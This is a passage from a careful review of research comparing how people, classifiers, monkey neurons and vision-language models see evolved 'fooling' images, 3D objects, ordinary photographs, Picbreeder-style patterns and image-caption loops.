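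A single label can therefore have both recognisable and unrecognisable images, and how foreign the network's "penguin" looks to an observer may depend on which run produced the picture.

Whether people see what the networks see in static also depends on how researchers made it. Dujmović and colleagues made their own by starting with random pixels and using gradients to adjust them until AlexNet or ResNet-18 had over 99% confidence in a label. Participants who saw three of these images with five photographs of the labelled object did no better than chance, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image. Agreement was also at chance for evolved static for handwritten digits.

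This differs from the 29% that Zhou and Firestone's participants achieved with eight evolved images. Zhou and Firestone point out that those images often have a faint object near the centre. One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues averaged AlexNet's confidence over ten crops of each image, so evolution favoured patterns that kept confidence high when shifted slightly. The gradient method doesn't require this. The gradient-made static is more foreign to people, but Dujmović and colleagues don't report testing whether images made for one of the two networks also fooled the other, so the static may depend on quirks of a single network.

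### Pictures that nine networks agree on

Strictly, an alien visual concept must be shared by several networks, so the last experiment by Dujmović and colleagues is the most relevant. They searched 10,000 evolved images for those to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. The ten included AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. The researchers chose 20 such images and showed them to 200 people, again with either random or similar alternatives.

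With random alternatives, participants did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. With similar ones, they did slightly but significantly worse than guessing. The paper also reports about 10% agreement between a random participant and a random network, which is hard to reconcile with its statistical test, because the test implies an average only a few points below 25%.

The similar alternatives came from a short naming task, which is the closest any of these experiments came to asking people what they saw without giving them a list. Twenty people wrote down three names for each picture, and the researchers used these names to guide their choice of ImageNet labels that didn't overlap in meaning with the networks' answer. Participants were choosing between the networks' label and labels based on what other people had seen in the picture, so it is unsurprising that they often preferred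 the labels based on human answers.

The selection of images also favoured disagreement between networks and people. Before settling on the 20, the first author removed any picture that depicted the labelled object. This makes sense for a study of fooling images, but it excludes cases where both see the same thing, so the result cannot show how often images that convince many networks also convince people.

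Agreement among networks doesn't guarantee that people will agree too. Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people tend to see a resemblance in any visible, robust image that fools several systems that have human-level accuracy. The 20 images fit that conjecture if "resemblance" means that the networks' label fits better than three random ones, but contradict it if that label has to be the one that fits best.

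Many CPPN images contain something that people can connect with the label, as Zhou and Firestone found. In the reply's experiments, too, people did better than chance when the alternative labels were random. But the stronger claim that people and networks generally agree does not hold.

### Pictures that people bred

Researchers can also reverse the task by having a network label a picture that a person has already named. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with Picbreeder images, AlexNet's top label was often related to the name the breeder had chosen.

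This is weaker evidence than the experiments with participants, because "often" doesn't give a rate and someone had to judge whether each label was related to the name. Breeders also knew what they had been aiming for, at least by the end, so a stranger might have named the same picture differently. Still, a label picked at random from AlexNet's 1,000 would rarely be related to the name.

Networks thus seem to recognize the objects in people's pictures better than people recognize the objects in networks' pictures. This could happen even if people and networks have the same visual features. If a network needs only yellow and dark bands to recognize a school bus, while people also expect wheels and windows, the network will recognize every school bus picture that people do. But adding wheels doesn't help a search guided by the network, so the search ends with bars that people don't recognize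 as a bus.

### Objects that have to work from six sides

If fooling images look strange because a network accepts one cue from one viewpoint, a stricter test should produce more recognisable results. Lehman and colleagues did something close to this in 2016 by evolving 3D objects in place of flat pictures, using a network similar to GoogLeNet to score them:

1. A CPPN takes the three coordinates of a point in space and gives the density and colour of the material there.
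2. The program repeats this for a grid of 20 × 20 × 20 points and draws a surface where the density crosses a threshold.
3. It makes six pictures of the object, turning it by 45 degrees each time and tilting every other view by 5 degrees.
4. The network scores each picture, and the program multiplies the six confidences for each label.

Multiplying the confidences penalises an object that fails from even one side. If five views get a confidence of 0.95 and the sixth gets 0.05, the average is 0.80 but the product is 0.04. An object with 0.80 from every side has the same average but a product of 0.26, so it would win easily.

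Evolving the background colour as well raised the network's confidence significantly, but evolving the lighting did not. The background is a familiar cue even though it is not part of the object. Lehman and colleagues suggest, for example, that a network may recognise a fish only against blue, because photographs of fish usually contain water.

The two longest runs each tested 2.5 million objects. In the more successful one, 18.2% of the labels had an object that scored an average confidence above 0.85 over the six views. Many objects, such as goblets, were roughly symmetrical around a vertical axis, since this is the easiest way to look right from every side. Others, including a conch and a Dalmatian, lacked this symmetry.

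Lehman and colleagues also had five of the objects 3D printed and showed photographs of the prints to the network. It labelled the starfish correctly. Its top label for the mushroom was bolete, a kind of wild mushroom. Its top label for the hammerhead shark was hammer, a mistake a person could easily understand.

#### The user study

To test whether people saw the resemblance, Lehman and colleagues recruited 23 participants through social media. In each of 20 questions, they asked participants to rank three pictures by how much each resembled a named category. The network had assigned the object in one picture to that category with over 95% confidence, and the object in another with about 20% confidence. It had confidently assigned the object in the third picture to a different category.

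Participants ranked both matching pictures significantly higher than the one from a different category, which was not the group's favourite in any of the 20 questions. If all three pictures had been equally likely to be the favourite each time, the probability of that result would have been (2/3)²⁰, or about 3 in 10,000.

This is good, properly controlled evidence that people could see a resemblance once they knew the label. It is weaker evidence that higher confidence from the network means a closer resemblance. People generally ranked the pictures in the same order as the network, but the statistical test Lehman and colleagues report compares the matching pictures with the unrelated one, not with each other.

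The study also asked only about labels for which evolution had succeeded, and the third picture was as easy to reject as Zhou and Firestone's random labels. The study had no flat images for comparison, so it cannot show that scoring six views made the results more recognisable. A direct test would show the same people flat and 3D images for the same labels, with similar alternatives.

### How people and networks sort ordinary photographs

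Evolved images exaggerate whatever a network responds to. Researchers can compare what networks and people normally rely on by giving both the same task with ordinary photographs.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used the odd-one-out task, which was also a test in the study of 162 vision models. They compared 4.7 million human choices for photographs of 1,854 objects with 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. To simulate each choice, they took three pictures, multiplied the network's activations for each pair entry by entry, and added up the products. The picture outside the pair with the highest total was the odd one out.

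An invented example shows how a network and a person can make different choices with the same two features.

| Photograph | Network: red, vehicle | Person: red, vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| White van | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Tomato | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |

For the network, the fire engine and the tomato have a total of 9, and the fire engine and the van have a total of only 1, so the van is the odd one out. For the person, the totals are reversed, so the tomato is the odd one out. The network and the person can each recognize both red things and vehicles, but they weigh the two features differently.

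Mahner and colleagues then looked for a small set of dimensions that would predict the real choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people and which from the network, judged whether the highest-scoring photographs on each dimension shared a meaning, an appearance or both. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, such as being food. Many more of the network's dimensions were about appearance, such as being round or green, or about both. Four other networks showed the same tendency.

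People can see properties of appearance too, such as whether something is round or green. The raters were unable to classify a similar share of the human dimensions (five of 68) and the network's (six of 70). People and the network therefore seem to differ mostly in how much weight each property gets.

The names of the dimensions can still be misleading. In the preprint of the study, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared human and network dimensions that seemed to match. A network dimension that appeared to be about animals gave very low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and mesh. Cages are common in photographs of animals, which may explain the grouping. They also found many cases in which people and the network picked the same odd one out because of different dimensions. The same concern applies to the 162-model study, whose participants also judged dimensions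 by their highest-scoring photographs.

Some of the human preference for meaning may come from the task. Someone comparing a fire engine with a tomato is likely to think about what the objects are for, not just how they look. The preprint does not show how much people rely on appearance when they simply recognise an object.

#### Broad groups and fine distinctions

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used the same task to find out where models and people disagree. They collected new human judgments on three kinds of question: those comparing objects from broadly different groups, those comparing things within one category, and those testing the boundary between categories. The table shows how often models made the same choice as the majority of participants, where guessing would give 33%.

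| Type of question | Ordinary models | Agreement among people | Models tuned on human-like judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad groups | 36.1–57.4% | 61.9% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 65.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Boundary between categories | 70.4–93.7% | 89.2% | up to 93.2% |

The models did best at the boundaries between categories, which classifiers learn from labels that people have chosen. They did worst on the broad groups, where one ordinary classifier was barely better than guessing. That classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. A classifier has to separate lizards from ferns, but its training does not reward it for placing lizards nearer to dogs than to ferns.

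Models that also handle text had a similar weakness. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as the better vision models, or slightly better, but worse than the tuned ones.

Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one model's output to fit human odd-one-out choices. They then used that model to judge millions of sets of ImageNet photographs and trained the other models on those judgments. The first adjustment has the form Wx + b, where x is the model's description of a picture. It can stretch, shrink and mix the features in x, but it cannot add information about the picture. Even so, the adjusted model matched people's choices on 61.7% of the test questions, close to the 66.7% ceiling set by disagreements among people.

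The model therefore already had much of what people use to group objects, but weighted it differently. It could still have other features that people lack, which the adjustment can give very little weight. *MAME*'s experiments with metamers suggest that some of these might be low-level, since people and models matched less well on low-level image features than on high-level ones.

### What a monkey's neurons prefer

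Using evolved images to compare people with networks is a little unfair, because nobody can run the same search on a whole human visual system. But Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) ran it on single neurons in monkeys in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, using a neuron's firing rate in place of a classifier's confidence. In each round of their method, XDream, an image-generating network produces a set of pictures, the monkey looks at them, and a genetic algorithm recombines and mutates the descriptions of those that made the neuron fire most to make the next set. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) later tested the method extensively on units in artificial networks in *XDream*.

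The evolved images made the neurons fire more than large numbers of natural images did. According to Neuroscience News' *These trippy images were designed by AI to super-stimulate monkey neurons*, the evolved images began as something like noise and took on shapes over minutes. Some came to resemble faces, or people in surgical scrubs whom the monkeys knew. Others became patterns that fit no clear category.

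So a neuron in a brain that sees faces and food normally can respond most strongly to an image that shows no particular object. An odd preferred image does not by itself show that a network sees in a non-human way. But the comparison is limited, because a neuron is more like a single unit inside a network than like the network's final label. A monkey whose neuron fires strongly at a pattern does not necessarily mistake it for anything, whereas AlexNet does label the bars "school bus".

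A later study, *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026), explains some of the strangeness. Wang and Ponce ran two searches at once for each recording site in the monkeys' brains, one with a generator that draws texture-like patterns and one with a generator that draws realistic objects. At one site, the first search produced a brown curved surface and the second a bird-like creature on grass. Both images evoked about equally strong responses, and the curve reappeared in the bird's neck. The neurons there seemed to respond to a local shape that can occur in many unrelated objects.

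The two pictures look nothing alike, although the same neurons selected both. Their style came from the generator, as does much of the style of fooling images.

The results also depend on where a neuron is in the brain. In the first visual area of the cortex, the search succeeded at all ten sites with textures and at none with objects. In a later area involved in recognising objects, it succeeded in 67 of 106 attempts with textures and 65 with objects, and the final responses to both were similar.

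Wang and Ponce ran the same pair of searches on units in artificial networks. Textures produced stronger responses in every layer they tested, including the final layer, which assigns objects to classes. This is better evidence of a difference between networks and brains than the strange look of the pictures, because both were given the same choice of images.

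## Image evolution guided by vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. When one replaces the classifier that selects images during evolution, a researcher can describe a goal in words or let the model choose the subject, instead of using a fixed list of labels. Because there is no fixed label to get wrong, the closest equivalent to an image that fools a classifier is one that the model selects for a meaning no person can find in it.

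In *Evolution & Foundation*, Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026) replaced the artist in a system for breeding three-dimensional forms with Google's Gemini, and gave it a goal in words. When Gemini chose from as many as 12 images at once, it tended to pick the earliest and seemed to overlook some of the later ones, so the researchers showed it two at a time. In each of 200 generations, it compared eight pairs and picked the form in each that looked more like the target, such as a chicken or the head of a fly.

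Some runs reached a recognisable result, but others got stuck. Runs aimed at a diatom, a microscopic alga with a glassy shell, often settled on spiky balls like sea urchins. Others settled on tight spirals like ammonites, which the form generator draws easily. These shapes look much more familiar than AlexNet's static, but the generator draws solid, organic-looking objects and could hardly have produced static.

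### Picbreeder without people

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, gave the models a much looser goal. They rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its visitors with vision-language models, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro. A session works as follows:

1. The model looks at 100 images from a shared archive: 20 each of the top-rated, the best new, the most often continued, the latest and a random selection. It picks one to continue from, or starts afresh with random CPPNs.
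2. The program produces 15 candidates.
3. The model chooses one or more of them as parents for the next 15. It can also change the strength of the mutations or switch between grey and colour.
4. After 20 generations, the model publishes one image to the archive and gives it a title.

Ten of these agents worked in parallel on the same archive, and fresh copies of the model rated the archive's images from 1 to 5. Each run had 2,000 sessions, each producing one image, and the researchers repeated each setting six times. Their human baseline was 9,758 images that people had published on the original site, along with each image's full ancestry.

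Unlike people, the agents worked in sessions of a fixed length. Human sessions averaged about 22 generations, although half lasted 11 or fewer. When Earle and colleagues let the agents decide when to publish, the agents published in quick succession and often submitted near-copies.

The agents also had less freedom than some descriptions suggest. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary by the company where several of the researchers work, describes a search with no target image and no explicit definition of progress. But the instructions in the paper tell every agent to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects. An agent can choose any object, but if it follows the instructions, it should discard a pattern it cannot name. This biases the experiment against unrecognisable images, so it is more interesting that some appeared anyway.

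### Measuring an archive

Earle and colleagues compared the archives on four measures.

Semantic recall measures how well an archive covers known objects. SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, turns pictures and words into embeddings. For each of 1,824 object names, the program finds the most similar image in the archive, and the score summarises how close these matches are. The paper defines the score using distances but treats higher scores as better, so the published figures are presumably average similarities.

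Visual coverage measures how varied the images are. The program picks 100 images one at a time, each as far as possible from those it has already picked. The score, r, is the largest distance from any remaining image to its nearest pick. The researchers measured distance with a version of SigLIP 2 tuned on human-like similarity judgments, so images that are far apart should look different to people.

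Each of the 100 picks was at least r away from all the earlier ones, and the most isolated remaining image is r away from its nearest pick. An archive with a score of r therefore contains 101 images that are all at least r apart. The score does not depend on how varied the other images are, so an archive with 101 very different images and 1,899 copies of a single image would score well.

Semantic coverage is the same calculation applied to captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro describes each image in one sentence, another model turns the sentences into embeddings, and the program calculates r for the embeddings.

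The last measure, tree balance, is high when the branches of the archive's family tree have similar numbers of descendants and low when a few branches dominate.

### How the archives compared

By default, an agent could see the current and previous steps of its session. The table compares this setting with people, random choice and some of the variants.

| Who chose the images | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
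|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of ten earlier steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| A quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
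| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

With the default settings, Gemini's archives were hardly more varied than those made by random choice, but they covered known objects much better. Their recall score was seven ninths of the way from the random-choice score to the human score.

The agents tended to get stuck on one subject. Some default archives contained dozens of slight variations on a fox or a fishbone. Agents that remembered ten steps kept publishing images of soda can lids. According to the project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, every image on one such run's top-rated list was a soda can lid with a perfect score of 5. Replacing a quarter of the selection steps with random ones made the archives more varied but the images less sharp.

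Another model wrote the personalities, which were short traits such as being drawn to the texture of overlapping feathers. The program added one to the instructions at the start of each session. With 100 personalities, recall equalled the human score. With 1,000, semantic coverage was slightly above the human score, but the standard error was 0.013, so the two were effectively tied. No setting matched people on visual coverage. Several settings beat people on tree balance, but random choice scored highest on that measure, so a high score is not necessarily a good result.

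Earle and colleagues still judged the human archive to be more diverse and evocative, with sharper images. As an example, they compare the ancestry of two similar cars. The human line went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. The agents' line went from an abstract bird through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, so most of its steps were already related to cars. This is only one pair of examples, and the overall judgment is the researchers' own. They recommend having other people judge the archives but have not yet done so. Their judgment is compatible with the scores, because coverage doesn't measure how well drawn an image is, and recall counts only the best match for each object.

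The agents also bred a skull, which can be compared with the two skull networks that Kumar and colleagues studied. Changing a single weight in the agents' network altered the picture fairly smoothly and usually left a skull, unlike in the network trained by gradient descent. But changing some weights in the network that people had bred opened the mouth or closed an eye, and no weight in the agents' network did this.

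### Different models, different pictures

Earle and colleagues compared archives bred by different vision-language models after 500 sessions and found clearly different styles. If the models had strong preferences in common, the archives should have contained similar images. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly bred mushroom-like forms and had lower recall than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, tended towards fine-grained noise, and two open models from the Qwen family collapsed into it completely.

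This is evidence against a shared preference for particular subjects, but the comparison was made only by eye, without measuring how much separate archives from the same model differ.

The noise could come from a shared preference or a shared failure. A model that mixes up which number belongs to which image chooses more or less at random, which also tends to produce messy pictures. Earle and colleagues mention that agents sometimes confuse the positions of images, and Banarse and colleagues had similar trouble when they showed Gemini more than two images at once.

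Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models that collapsed into noise, did better at a simpler task. In *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model* (Krol and McCormack, 2026), it compared abstract line drawings two at a time according to written criteria. An artist evolving drawings this way had more control than with a method that scored each drawing separately. One example prompt includes an instruction to rank "messy noise" lower. The drawings came from a different generator, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the collapse depends on the task and instructions as well as the model.

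### Patterns that only the model could name

The best candidates for alien concepts appeared in the runs with 1,000 personalities. Between 10 and 20% of each archive, or 200 to 400 images, consisted of fine-grained, mostly grey patterns that the researchers could not interpret. These patterns were almost absent from the other settings. Yet the 1,000-personality archives had the highest semantic coverage, which means that Gemini's captions for their images were unusually varied. Earle and colleagues liken the patterns to adversarial attacks and, on their website, to the fooling images of 2014.

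The high score does not show that the patterns contain varied meanings. Only 101 distinct captions are needed to produce it, and 200 to 400 patterns could easily supply them. Gemini's captions would also be far apart if it could not identify the patterns and made up a description for each one. Recalculating the score without the patterns would show how much they contributed, but the paper does not report this.

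Gemini 2.5 Pro both selected the images and wrote the captions, so the measure is not an independent check. A quirk that led it to connect a pattern with a concept during selection could also affect the caption.

The agents' personalities may explain many of the patterns. Some amount to a preference for noise, such as a liking for bad analogue television reception, and a person might agree that a grey, flickering pattern fits. Others call for a visual representation of guilt, or the visual equivalent of the smell of cinnamon. An agent with such an instruction still has to choose from 15 abstract images, and its choice may reflect role-playing more than any feature it detects.

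Earle and colleagues suggest that a pattern might consistently match one agent's preference, or might be a "hub" that many agents select for different reasons. They propose captioning the same image repeatedly to see how much the descriptions vary. This would test whether one model describes an image consistently, but not whether other models describe it the same way. Nobody has compared how several models describe the patterns, so the resemblance to fooling images is suggestive at most. This comparison is needed because the nearly blank images made for one version of CLIP rarely worked on another.

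### Loops of pictures and captions

Models can also drift towards certain images without any selection. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL generated an image from a text prompt, LLaVA described the image in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt.

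The experiment started with 100 prompts that a novelty search had made very different from one another. It ran each prompt at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random LLaVA's wording is, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room.

The researchers measured the drift as the cosine distance between descriptions, which is 0 for identical embeddings and 1 for unrelated ones. The final descriptions were about 0.85 to 0.87 from the starting ones, so little of the original meaning remained. Successive descriptions were only about 0.13 to 0.22 apart, and this distance settled after roughly 20 rounds. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) also reports that a similar loop stabilised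 quickly.

Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. They call the results "visual elevator music".

The count of 12 groups is approximate. The sorting method divides any collection into groups, and the researchers chose the number beyond which more groups added little. One group includes both landscapes and animals. The method gave 14 to 20 groups for single temperatures, more than for all the runs together. The researchers take this as a sign that the endpoints overlap across temperatures, but it may also reflect how rough the method is. They also told LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which probably favours dramatic scenery.

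When Hintze and colleagues tested every combination of four image generators and four captioning models, with 40 starting prompts each, the runs again ended in clusters of similar images, with slight differences between model pairs. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in step size, and the choice of generator only 0.2%.

#### Why the loops end somewhere familiar

The loops converged on recognisable scenes, while some of the Picbreeder archives filled up with unrecognisable patterns. The two set-ups preserve different features. In each round of a loop, one model describes the picture in 50 words and the generator draws a new picture from those words alone, so a feature that has no name is lost in the first round. The loops would therefore end in nameable scenes even if both models had many features that people lack.

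In the Picbreeder experiment, the vision-language model only has to choose which pictures survive. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) can draw patterns that no caption describes, and selection can strengthen them over many generations. This makes the experiment a better way to look for non-human visual features, but selection can also preserve the quirks of a single model just as easily.

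Loops can still reveal which associations different systems share. In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran them on systems from OpenAI, StepFun and Qwen. For each of 400 pairs of everyday concepts, such as a cow and a Coke, they ran five rounds three times and counted how often both concepts were still present. The correlation between any two systems was between 0.475 and 0.506, which, when squared, means that one system's results account for about a quarter of the variation in another's. The true overlap may be somewhat larger, because counts from only 15 observations per pair are noisy, and noise lowers the correlation.

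The similarity of two concepts in meaning or appearance poorly predicted whether the pair survived in OpenAI's system. The systems therefore seem to share some associations that are not obvious from the concepts themselves. But all the concepts came from a list of 150 common ones, so the experiment could only find unexpected links between familiar things.

### Testing whether models share a reading

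Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, used a method that could be adapted to the uninterpretable patterns. They showed six models 4,950 plain grey objects, such as chairs and bottles, and ranked the objects on qualities such as elegance. For elegance, they subtracted each model's embedding of "messy" from its embedding of "elegant" and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction d. An object with embedding e has the score e·d. Only the rankings, not the scores, can be compared across models.

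The average rank correlation between models was 0.36 for qualities like elegance and 0.44 for geometric properties such as tall or short. For irrelevant pairs of words, such as "sweet" and "sour", it was 0.14. Unrelated rankings would average zero, so the models agreed slightly even when they ranked grey chairs by sweetness. Showing that two models share a concept such as guilt would therefore take more than one pattern that both link with it. They would have to agree across many patterns, and clearly more than they do on irrelevant words.

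Researchers could rank the Picbreeder patterns in the same way, using the traits for which agents had selected them, and then ask people to do the same. Together with the repeated captions that Earle and colleagues propose, this would separate four cases:

| One model's repeated readings | Other models | People | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary widely | Not needed | Not needed | The model is guessing |
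| Stay the same | Disagree | See nothing | A quirk of one model |
| Stay the same | Agree | See the same thing | A familiar feature in an unusual form |
| Stay the same | Agree | See nothing | A candidate for an alien concept |

The models should come from different companies, since two versions of Gemini could share a quirk. Even then, they may have learned from many of the same captioned pictures. Bux and colleagues caution that agreement between their six models does not rule out an effect of shared training data.
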